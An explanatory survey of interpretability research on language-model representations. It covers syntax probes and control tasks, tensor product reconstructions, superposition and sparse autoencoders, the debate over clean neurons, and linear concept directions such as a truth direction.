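Linguists often describe a sentence with a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the tree links "chef" directly to "was", because the chef was out of food. "Store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but several links away in the tree. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. One can rebuild the tree from all these distances by linking each pair of words at distance 1.

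The probe is a matrix B that maps each activation h to a new vector Bh. The squared distance between two words is then

d(i, j)² = |B(h_i − h_j)|²

Gradient descent adjusts B to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances in a collection of hand-parsed sentences. The language model's weights stay fixed, and every sentence uses the same B. Since B can shrink some coordinates and stretch others, learning B amounts to choosing a new inner product for the space.

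Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, which can be explained geometrically. Suppose each link in the tree is a step of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Two words that are m links apart are then separated by m of these steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared distance is m. Ordinary distances could not fit most trees exactly. If three words are all linked to a fourth, each would have to be 1 unit from the fourth and 2 units from the other two. The fourth word would then have to lie halfway between each pair of the others, which is impossible.

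Hewitt and Manning scored the probe on new sentences. For each sentence, they connected the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, then counted how many of the true links that tree contained, ignoring their direction.

| Vectors | Correct links | Correlation with tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| No model: link each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's input layer, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
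| Weighted average of the input vectors in the sentence | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| ELMo's input passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The most informative baseline is an untrained layer the same size as ELMo's first layer. Its weights are random, so it mixes in context without having learned any grammar. Its trees were mostly simple variations on a chain of neighboring words. ELMo scored 77 percent, about 17 percentage points more than this baseline, so the gain from training was large but much smaller than the raw score might suggest.

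The same approach works for depth, the number of links between a word and the top of the tree. A second matrix, trained so that |Bh|² matches depth, identified the top word in 90.1 percent of sentences for layer 16 of BERT-large, compared with 64.4 percent for the untrained layer. The distance probe also needs only a small part of the space. Mapping to more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve its results further, although BERT-large's vectors have 1,024.

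ELMo and BERT were trained without parse trees, but the probe was trained on thousands of them, so some of its accuracy might come from that training rather than from the models' vectors.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Manning's baselines partly address this concern, because the same probe did worse on vectors without learned context. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a more general check of how much a probe could have learned by itself.

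The main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. For example, "ran" might always be tagged as a preposition and "the" as a plural noun. Because the tags are random, a probe can only learn them by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

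Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with a neural network that has one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Both used the vectors from ELMo's first layer.

- Linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- Probe with a hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the second probe can memorize arbitrary tags nearly as well as it predicts real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

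The two probes also made different mistakes. The probe with the hidden layer often labeled "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately and combined them itself. If so, its output reflected the probe's own computation as well as information in ELMo.

Selectivity can also change comparisons between layers.

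| Vectors | Accuracy of the linear probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layer | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 |

A probe predicts real tags less accurately from ELMo's layer 2 than from layer 1, and only slightly more accurately than from an untrained network. But the probe also has more trouble memorizing random tags from layer 2, probably because word identity is harder to recover there. Its accuracy on real tags from layer 2 must then depend more on information that ELMo has derived from context.

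Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The best model for the control task is therefore a pure memorizer, which makes the control task a strange comparison for a task that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its probe scored 74.48 percent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that the vectors cannot contain the random tags, because each tag depends only on the word and the vectors contain information about which word it is.

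An alternative is to measure how compactly one can describe the labels given the vectors. This reflects both the probe's final accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) argues that the approach avoids the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

Researchers still use control tasks, often designed to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat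 this control, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### A whole sentence in one vector

Even a highly selective probe shows only that a vector contains one kind of information, which may be a small part of what is there. McCoy and colleagues instead tried to write down an equation that rebuilds the entire vector from the words of a list or sentence. Their method is called DISCOVER, and McCoy and others introduced an earlier version for recurrent networks in 2019.

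The equation has to record which word fills which position, because simply adding the word vectors would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same sum. It uses the tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, a co-author of the paper, proposed decades ago. Each word, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table containing the product of each coordinate of f with each coordinate of r.

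Suppose cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1), with the role vectors subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the sum of the two tensor products for each sentence is

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The two sentences now have different tables. Multiplying the first table by the subject vector returns its first column, (1, 2), which is the vector for cats. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) generalizes this step, called unbinding. Unbinding works exactly if each role has a matching vector whose inner product is 1 with that role and 0 with all the others.

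The full equation for a vector E is

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The matrix W and the vector b turn the table into a vector of the right size. They can also rotate and stretch the space, so the structure may not be visible in any single coordinate.

In DISCOVER, the researchers first choose a set of roles, such as positions counted from the left. They then use gradient descent to find the values of f, r, W and b that bring the equation's output as close as possible to the network's vectors. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the equation's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

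McCoy and colleagues first tested this on small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Roles that combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right worked best overall. With these roles, average accuracy was 97.3 percent in the worst of the 12 combinations of design and task, and above 99 percent in the rest. Roles based on neighboring letters did worse, even though there were 729 of them and only 21 of the position roles, so the fit is not merely due to more adjustable numbers. Giving every letter the same role failed on all three tasks.

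McCoy and colleagues found that a single activation in the seven large language models can hold every word of a short sentence, and often of a longer one. They studied the activation at the period after a list or sentence, the first position where information about the whole sentence is available. They trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the words from this vector, and counted an answer as correct only if every word was right. The transformer reconstructed all sentences like "The spy helped the poet" correctly, and its accuracy was typically above 85 percent on lists of three to five nouns and above 50 percent on more complex sentences.

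The same transformer did about as well on lists and simple sentences when it received vectors from the DISCOVER equation instead of the real activations. On complex sentences it did better with the equation's vectors, and for the middle layer of GPT-OSS its accuracy rose from 71 to 96 percent. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real activations have the same structure but with noise. However, the comparison favors the equation, which starts from the actual words and so cannot lose any of them. The 96 percent accuracy shows that the transformer relies on this structure, but the 71 percent is a better guide to how much of the sentence it could recover from the real activation.

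Roles based on the parse tree fitted the vectors of these periods much less well than roles based on word order. This suggests that the summary at the period mainly preserves word order. The result does not contradict Hewitt and Manning, who compared the vectors of individual words.

These tests used a newly trained transformer for the reconstruction, so they could not show that a language model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-OSS on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, and at every layer replaced its activations for the variable part of the input with vectors computed from equations. The best equation treated each token's vector as a sum over that token and all the earlier ones, with roles designed for the task. With these vectors, GPT-OSS performed almost as well as with its own activations, and the largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

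The equation also predicts how to edit an activation. To change the third letter of a list from Z to U, the researchers subtract the part for "Z in third place" and add the part for "U in third place". In GPT-OSS, 31 types of edit produced the intended output 90.3 percent of the time on average. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 percent of the time. Changing a word usually required editing only that word's own vectors. Moving a word to another position worked much less well unless the researchers also edited other tokens' vectors, which suggests that information about structure is spread across the sentence.

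The models seem to build most combinations, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", from reusable parts, although a separate vector for each combination would be a simpler explanation. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some combinations out when fitting the equation. If every combination had its own unrelated vector, the equation would do no better than chance at placing the words in new combinations. With three of them, it would be right one time in six. It did far better than this for nearly all the networks, with arithmetic in GPT-OSS among the exceptions.

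Researchers must still propose the roles for DISCOVER, and these inputs all followed fixed templates. Ordinary text does not come with a list of roles. McCoy and colleagues also leave open how a network would compute these sums, since its layers do not normally calculate tensor products.

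## Fitting more concepts than dimensions, 2020 to 2026

McCoy and colleagues rebuilt activations by adding up many parts, which raises the question of how many separate concepts a vector with d coordinates can hold. The answer would be d if each concept had its own coordinate, but researchers have found many neurons that respond to things with no obvious connection. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, a network that Google built in 2014 to recognize objects in photographs, where one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), published by Trenton Bricken and colleagues on the website Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

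Such neurons are called polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite orthogonal. Neurons can also be polysemantic simply because the concepts' directions don't line up with the neurons' axes, and the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against confusing the two. For example, a network with two neurons might place two concepts on the diagonals between the axes. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though the network has enough dimensions to give each concept its own neuron. Polysemanticity can therefore depend on whether a network has any reason to align concepts with its axes.

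### When the axes should matter

The privileged basis of a feed-forward block comes from ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Suppose concept A lies along (0.71, 0.71) and concept B along (0.71, −0.71). If only B is present, ReLU turns its vector into (0.71, 0), which has an inner product of 0.5 with both directions, so the next layer can no longer distinguish B from A by these inner products. If each concept had its own axis, ReLU would leave both intact, so training favors aligning concepts with neurons.

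Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2022 by strengthening the effect. They replaced the usual nonlinearity with SoLU, which multiplies each value by its softmax probability within the layer. This turns (4, 1) into about (3.8, 0.05) but (4, 4) into (2, 2), so a concept spread over two neurons loses half its strength. In blind ratings, the share of neurons with an easily understood meaning rose from 35 to 60 percent. The network also needed an extra step that rescales the layer's output. The summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* explains that concepts that don't align with neurons may survive at low strength until this step restores them, in which case SoLU makes some concepts easier to see and hides others.

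The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, yet some of its coordinates stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out the rescaling steps and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and came to suspect the Adam optimizer, which adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. They also trained a transformer with random rotations between the stream and the blocks that read from it. This model had no special axes but learned about as well as an ordinary transformer, so transformers do not need such axes.

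### Counting nearly orthogonal directions

A space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other, but far more fit if the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees. If we rotate the space so that one of two random vectors of length 1 lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. At d = 3,584, the width of several language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the standard deviation is about 0.017.

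Large cosines become rare very quickly. The probability that two random vectors have a cosine above ε in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N vectors form about N²/2 pairs, so some set of about e^(dε²/4) vectors has no pair above ε. At d = 3,584, this guarantees about 7,800 directions if the limit is 0.1 and about 570 million if it is 0.15.

The difficulty is reading the concepts back out. If an activation is the sum of several concept vectors, its inner product with one of them gives that concept's strength plus a little interference from each of the others. When k other concepts are present at full strength in random directions, the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d). This is 0.05 for ten concepts, which hardly matters when the signal is 1, but 0.53 for a thousand, which makes many readings wrong. So an activation can use only a small number of the millions of available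 directions at a time.

### Five concepts in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied whether training would find such an arrangement in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), also on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Their network receives n numbers, each standing for a concept. A number is 0 with some fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to restore it:

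h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the vector for one concept, and multiplying h by the transpose, Wᵀ, gives the inner product of h with each of those vectors. Training minimizes the squared errors, weighted by each concept's importance. Without the ReLU, the network behaves like principal component analysis and keeps only the m most important concepts.

The smallest case has two concepts and a single dimension. The network can either keep one concept and always output the average for the other, or store the first as +1 and the second as −1. In the shared dimension, when only one concept is present, ReLU sets the output for the absent one to zero. When both are present, they partly cancel. If each concept is present with probability p, the expected error is p/3 − p²/4 for dropping a concept and p²/3 for sharing the dimension.

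| Probability that a concept is present | Error if one is dropped | Error if both share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing is better once p falls below 4/7, because collisions become rare faster than the concepts do. A collision requires both concepts to be present at once.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues then trained networks with five concepts and two dimensions. When every concept was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. At a sparsity of 80 percent it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90 percent it stored all five, as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighboring corners are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.31, and corners further apart have a cosine of −0.81. If the vectors have length 1 and only one concept is present, at full strength,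 its inner product is 1 and the other four concepts get false readings equal to these cosines. ReLU removes the two negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two positive ones. The bias also lowers the correct reading to 0.69, which longer vectors can make up for.

The arrangement fails when two concepts that are not neighbors occur together. Their vectors add up to one that points at the corner between them, which belongs to a third concept that is absent. The sum has an inner product of 0.62 with the absent concept and only 0.19 with each of the two present, so the network detects the wrong concept.

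In this set-up h is linear, like the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues also tried a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which gives it a privileged basis. At low sparsity each hidden neuron represented one concept, and at high sparsity neurons became polysemantic, like the cat and car neuron. But the researchers had chosen the concepts in advance and made them independent of one another, and no such list of concepts is available for a real network.

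### What a search engine cannot return

Search is a harder task for an embedding space, because people may ask for any combination of documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, connect this to known results in learning theory. If a search engine ranks documents by their inner product with the query's vector, the dimension of the vectors limits how many different sets of documents it can return as top results.

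Suppose the pentagon's corners are five documents and a search returns the two with the highest cosine similarity to the query. Those two are always neighbors on the circle, so only five of the ten possible pairs can be returned, and no training can produce the others in two dimensions. In general, for a fixed dimension, the number of possible rankings grows only as a power of the number of documents, while the number of possible sets of documents grows exponentially.

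To find out when this matters in practice, Weller and colleagues optimized document and query vectors directly with gradient descent, without using any text. They added documents until the optimization could no longer make every pair of documents the top results for some query. Extrapolating from small dimensions, they estimated that this happens at about 500,000 documents for d = 512, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096. Web search covers far more documents. A real embedding model should fail with fewer documents, because it has to compute its vectors from text.

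They also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents that each list things a person likes and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?". Each query has two correct documents. The best embedding models of the time placed less than 20 percent of the correct documents among their first 100 results. A traditional word-matching method did far better. It uses one axis per term, as Salton's system did, so it has many thousands of dimensions.

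For pairs, though, four dimensions are enough for any number of documents placed along the curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t), so the estimated breaking points are not strict limits. For documents at t = a and t = b, the expression (1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b)) is 0 at those two points and positive everywhere else. It expands to a constant plus a weighted sum of the four coordinates, so a query made of those weights with their signs reversed ranks these two documents ahead of all others. But with a million evenly spaced documents, the gap between their scores and the next highest can be less than one ten-billionth, too small to register in the 32-bit numbers that most software uses. Dimension, numerical precision and what gradient descent can find all contribute to the limit that Weller and colleagues measured.

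### Sparse autoencoders

If a network has packed its concepts, one might try to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that receives an activation x and rewrites it as a sum of a few vectors from a long list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and f contains the amount of each. Training minimizes |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term pushes x̂ toward x, and the second pushes most of the amounts to zero. For the pentagon, a good solution would have five columns in D, one per corner, even though the activations have only two coordinates.

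Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and learned 4,096 directions in their main experiment. A person rated how well the neurons and directions could be explained, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median learned direction scored 12. Sparse autoencoders then became a standard tool and also worked on image models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found detectors for curves at orientations that no single neuron covered, and divided some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

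A readable list of directions can still be incomplete or wrong. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's copy typically makes its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, name sparse autoencoders among several methods that give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans detected a response to human emotions in a dead salmon. An autoencoder trained on a random network may be picking up structure in the input text, which random weights do not destroy. If so, finding a readable direction is weak evidence that the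 network learned it.

Meanwhile, neurons began to look more useful as units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace which parts of a model produce a given output.

### Cammarata's case against superposition

Nick Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence for superposition, withdrew it in October 2026. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, written at the company Goodfire, argues for the working hypothesis that networks group related things together and that researchers misread the results as arbitrary packing.

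The most direct evidence is a retrained InceptionV1. In the original network, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways other designers had used to help deep layers learn, but kept the model's size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. This is hard to explain if a shortage of neurons caused the problem, because the new network was no larger. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each. Under superposition, one would expect the smaller versions to have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

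He then returned to the circuit that had introduced the idea. In 2020, Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues had shown that a car detector in InceptionV1 spread its output into neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. They interpreted this as the network storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which later neurons could read back out. That would require some later neuron to respond to the combination, and Cammarata now reports that none does. He also knows of no other published circuit of this type. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes his explanation that the neuron responding to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

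Cammarata proposes replacing superposition with an account he calls recursive generalization. On this account, a neuron that detects one thing can come to detect related things during training, and then things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", and later also detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that its inputs were unrelated. Superposition implies that it is largely arbitrary which concepts share a neuron, because many groupings would serve almost equally well. If recursive generalization is right, it should be possible to trace a chain of related steps through training. Cammarata says he has found one wherever he looked, including when he retrained the original architecture of InceptionV1 and followed its least legible neurons.

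For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this model multiplies two quantities, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and counts them separately.

- About 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7 percent have two related jobs.
- The remaining 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

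The scores from 2023 were far lower. The median score in Bricken's model was 0 out of 14, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found good explanations for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7 percent.

The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent does not measure progress on one scale, because the models, tools and definitions all changed between the two dates. Splitting neurons into poles separates meanings that a rater in 2023 would have counted together. Cammarata also says the figure depends on where one draws the line for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. A deeper problem is that people, and the AI systems that now do much of this work, can find a link between almost any two things if they look for one. To show that the groupings are not arbitrary, one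 would need raters to judge random groupings under the same conditions.

### How well the neurons hold up

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, avoids part of this problem by testing explanations by what they predict. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and other models used it to make predictions. From the descriptions, a judge could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Simulating the activations token by token is harder. When a neuron was strongly active, the simulated values undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching it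 off. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic, but report that most have one role, or one that has by far the largest effect. They found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the expert blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent, so the model's performance depends mostly on a small share of strong activations.

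inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this last measurement on 23 open models and got a less encouraging picture. Allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss, the share of neurons a model needs for each token does fall with size, from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a short description, an explanation of one token that lists hundreds of thousands of them is not one that a person can read. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse once one counts the expert block that is always switched on, and it then keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

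Some neurons look polysemantic because unrelated inputs activate them, even though their output represents one concept. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact. In Part 2, single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

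Newsroom America also reports other researchers' reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. These objections are mostly about how much readable neurons help. None is about the retrained InceptionV1, which remains the strongest part of the case. The curve detectors that sparse autoencoders found in the original network are not a clear counterexample either, because a combination of neurons for neighboring orientations groups related things. Cammarata leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

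testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern about both Goodfire texts. One reason to look inside a model is to anticipate behavior that nobody has seen yet, so it matters which prompts researchers use. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may be wrong for the unusual input that matters most.

### Clean neurons and a crowded stream

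None of this is direct evidence of how concepts are stored in the residual stream. In the first version of the 2022 toy model, each of the five outputs after the ReLU responds to only one concept, while the two-dimensional space before them packs in all five. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects large language models to be similar, with packing in the stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression much more because all the layers share it. Packing in both places would produce too much interference, and the circuitry to correct the errors would probably use more capacity than the packing saves.

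A transformer's output layer computes more scores from the residual stream than the stream has dimensions. Qwen3.5-0.8B takes 1,024 numbers and computes a score for each of about 248,000 tokens, using one inner product per token. This works because only a few tokens need a high score at any moment. It doesn't prove that the model packs unrelated concepts together, since the vectors for "dog", "Dog" and "dogs" can share most of their direction, and a modest number of shared properties might account for much of the table of token vectors.

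Neurons must share directions in the stream as well. The largest Gemma 3 model has a stream of 5,376 dimensions, so the 286,000 neurons it needs for a token outnumber the dimensions by 53 to 1. If they all added vectors of equal strength in random directions, the interference on any one of them would be about √53, or roughly seven, times as strong as its signal, and the stream would be unreadable. So either large groups of neurons write along common directions, a few neurons are much stronger than the rest, or later layers cancel much of what earlier ones wrote. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons with related meanings contribute to one fact, which suggests that at least some neurons work together.

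Sparse autoencoders cannot show how many concepts a network represents, because the researcher chooses the number of directions. The website Neuronpedia displays one for the residual stream of Qwen3-32B with about 65,000 directions, more than ten times the stream's 5,120 dimensions, but it could have been trained with half or twice as many. Its direction number 52,000, automatically labeled "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle", is no easier to interpret than the polysemantic neurons that sparse autoencoders were meant to replace.

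Less direct evidence comes from how models improve with size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) extends the toy model to 1,000 concepts that differ in frequency. Concept vectors end up with a length near 1 or near 0, so the network either stores a concept or drops it, and it tends to store the frequent ones. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights during training, controls how many it stores. When it stores nearly all of them, the error comes mainly from interference between vectors. The average squared cosine between two vectors is about 1/d, so the error falls in inverse proportion to the dimension d. The loss of several families of open language models falls with their width in roughly this way. This is what one would expect if the residual stream stores more concepts than it has dimensions, although wider models also differ in other ways, such as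 their number of layers and neurons.

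## Concepts as directions, 2023 to 2026

The plural offset in word2vec, Bolukbasi's gender direction and the columns of a sparse autoencoder all suggest that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space. Researchers call this general claim the linear representation hypothesis, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 447 papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

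### Three claims

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three claims:

- Offsets: pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", have parallel offsets.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from an activation.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

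They studied the last step of a language model, where the final activation h meets the stored vector g(y) of each token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(h · g(y)), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (g(queen) − g(king))

If the offsets of all male–female pairs are positive multiples of one direction v, the right-hand side is a multiple of h · v for every pair. The direction v is then a linear probe for gender, so at this last step the first claim implies the second.

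The third claim needs another vector, w. Adding cw to h changes the logarithm above by c times the inner product of w with the offset. w must have a positive inner product with v to raise the probability of "queen" relative to "king", and it must be at right angles to the English–French direction to leave the choice between English and French unchanged. It must also be at right angles to the direction of every other concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian are not, since a word cannot be in French and Russian at once.

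They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, including verb endings, plurals, countries and their capitals, and translations. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how well that pair's offset lined up with it. For all but one concept, the relation between a thing and one of its parts, the real pairs lined up much better than 100,000 random pairs of words. Random pairs are a weaker test than the shuffled pairs Fournier and colleagues used, so the result for countries and capitals may again be partly due to the separation between the two kinds of word.

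Park and colleagues could also steer the model's predictions by adding the gender vector. Without it, the most likely word after "Long live the" was "king". As they added more of the vector, "queen" became the most likely word and "king" eventually fell out of the top five.

### Reading places and dates

A probe can also predict quantities that vary continuously. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through LLaMA-2 models, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for dates, such as the year a historical figure died. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the table gives R², the share of the variation in new examples that the probe accounts for. The nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of 256 units.

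| What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe gains almost nothing, so whatever information about place and time a probe can find here is available to a linear one.

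A probe could score well on the world map even if the activations contained only a separate direction for each country. It could learn each country's latitude from the training examples and place every town at its country's center. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location, which would average 0.5 for random guesses. Leaving out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. They consider this only weak evidence against the country explanation, because the model could also have directions for larger regions. When they left out whole centuries of historical figures, the error in predicted dates rose only from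 0.115 to 0.119.

They also found single neurons that track dates. In the 7-billion-parameter model, fixing one such neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. This is better evidence than the probe's accuracy that the model uses its information about dates, though the test covered only a few prompts.

### Changing false to true

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used intervention as its main test. Marks and Tegmark took simple statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They then gave a LLaMA-2 model two statements about Spanish vocabulary labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. While the model processed the third statement, they added the direction to activations near the end of that statement if it was false,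 or subtracted it if it was true.

A score of 0 means the change had no effect. A score of 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. The directions came from statements about cities, so the Spanish statements also tested whether the directions carry over to a new subject.

| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
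|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| The same statements | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
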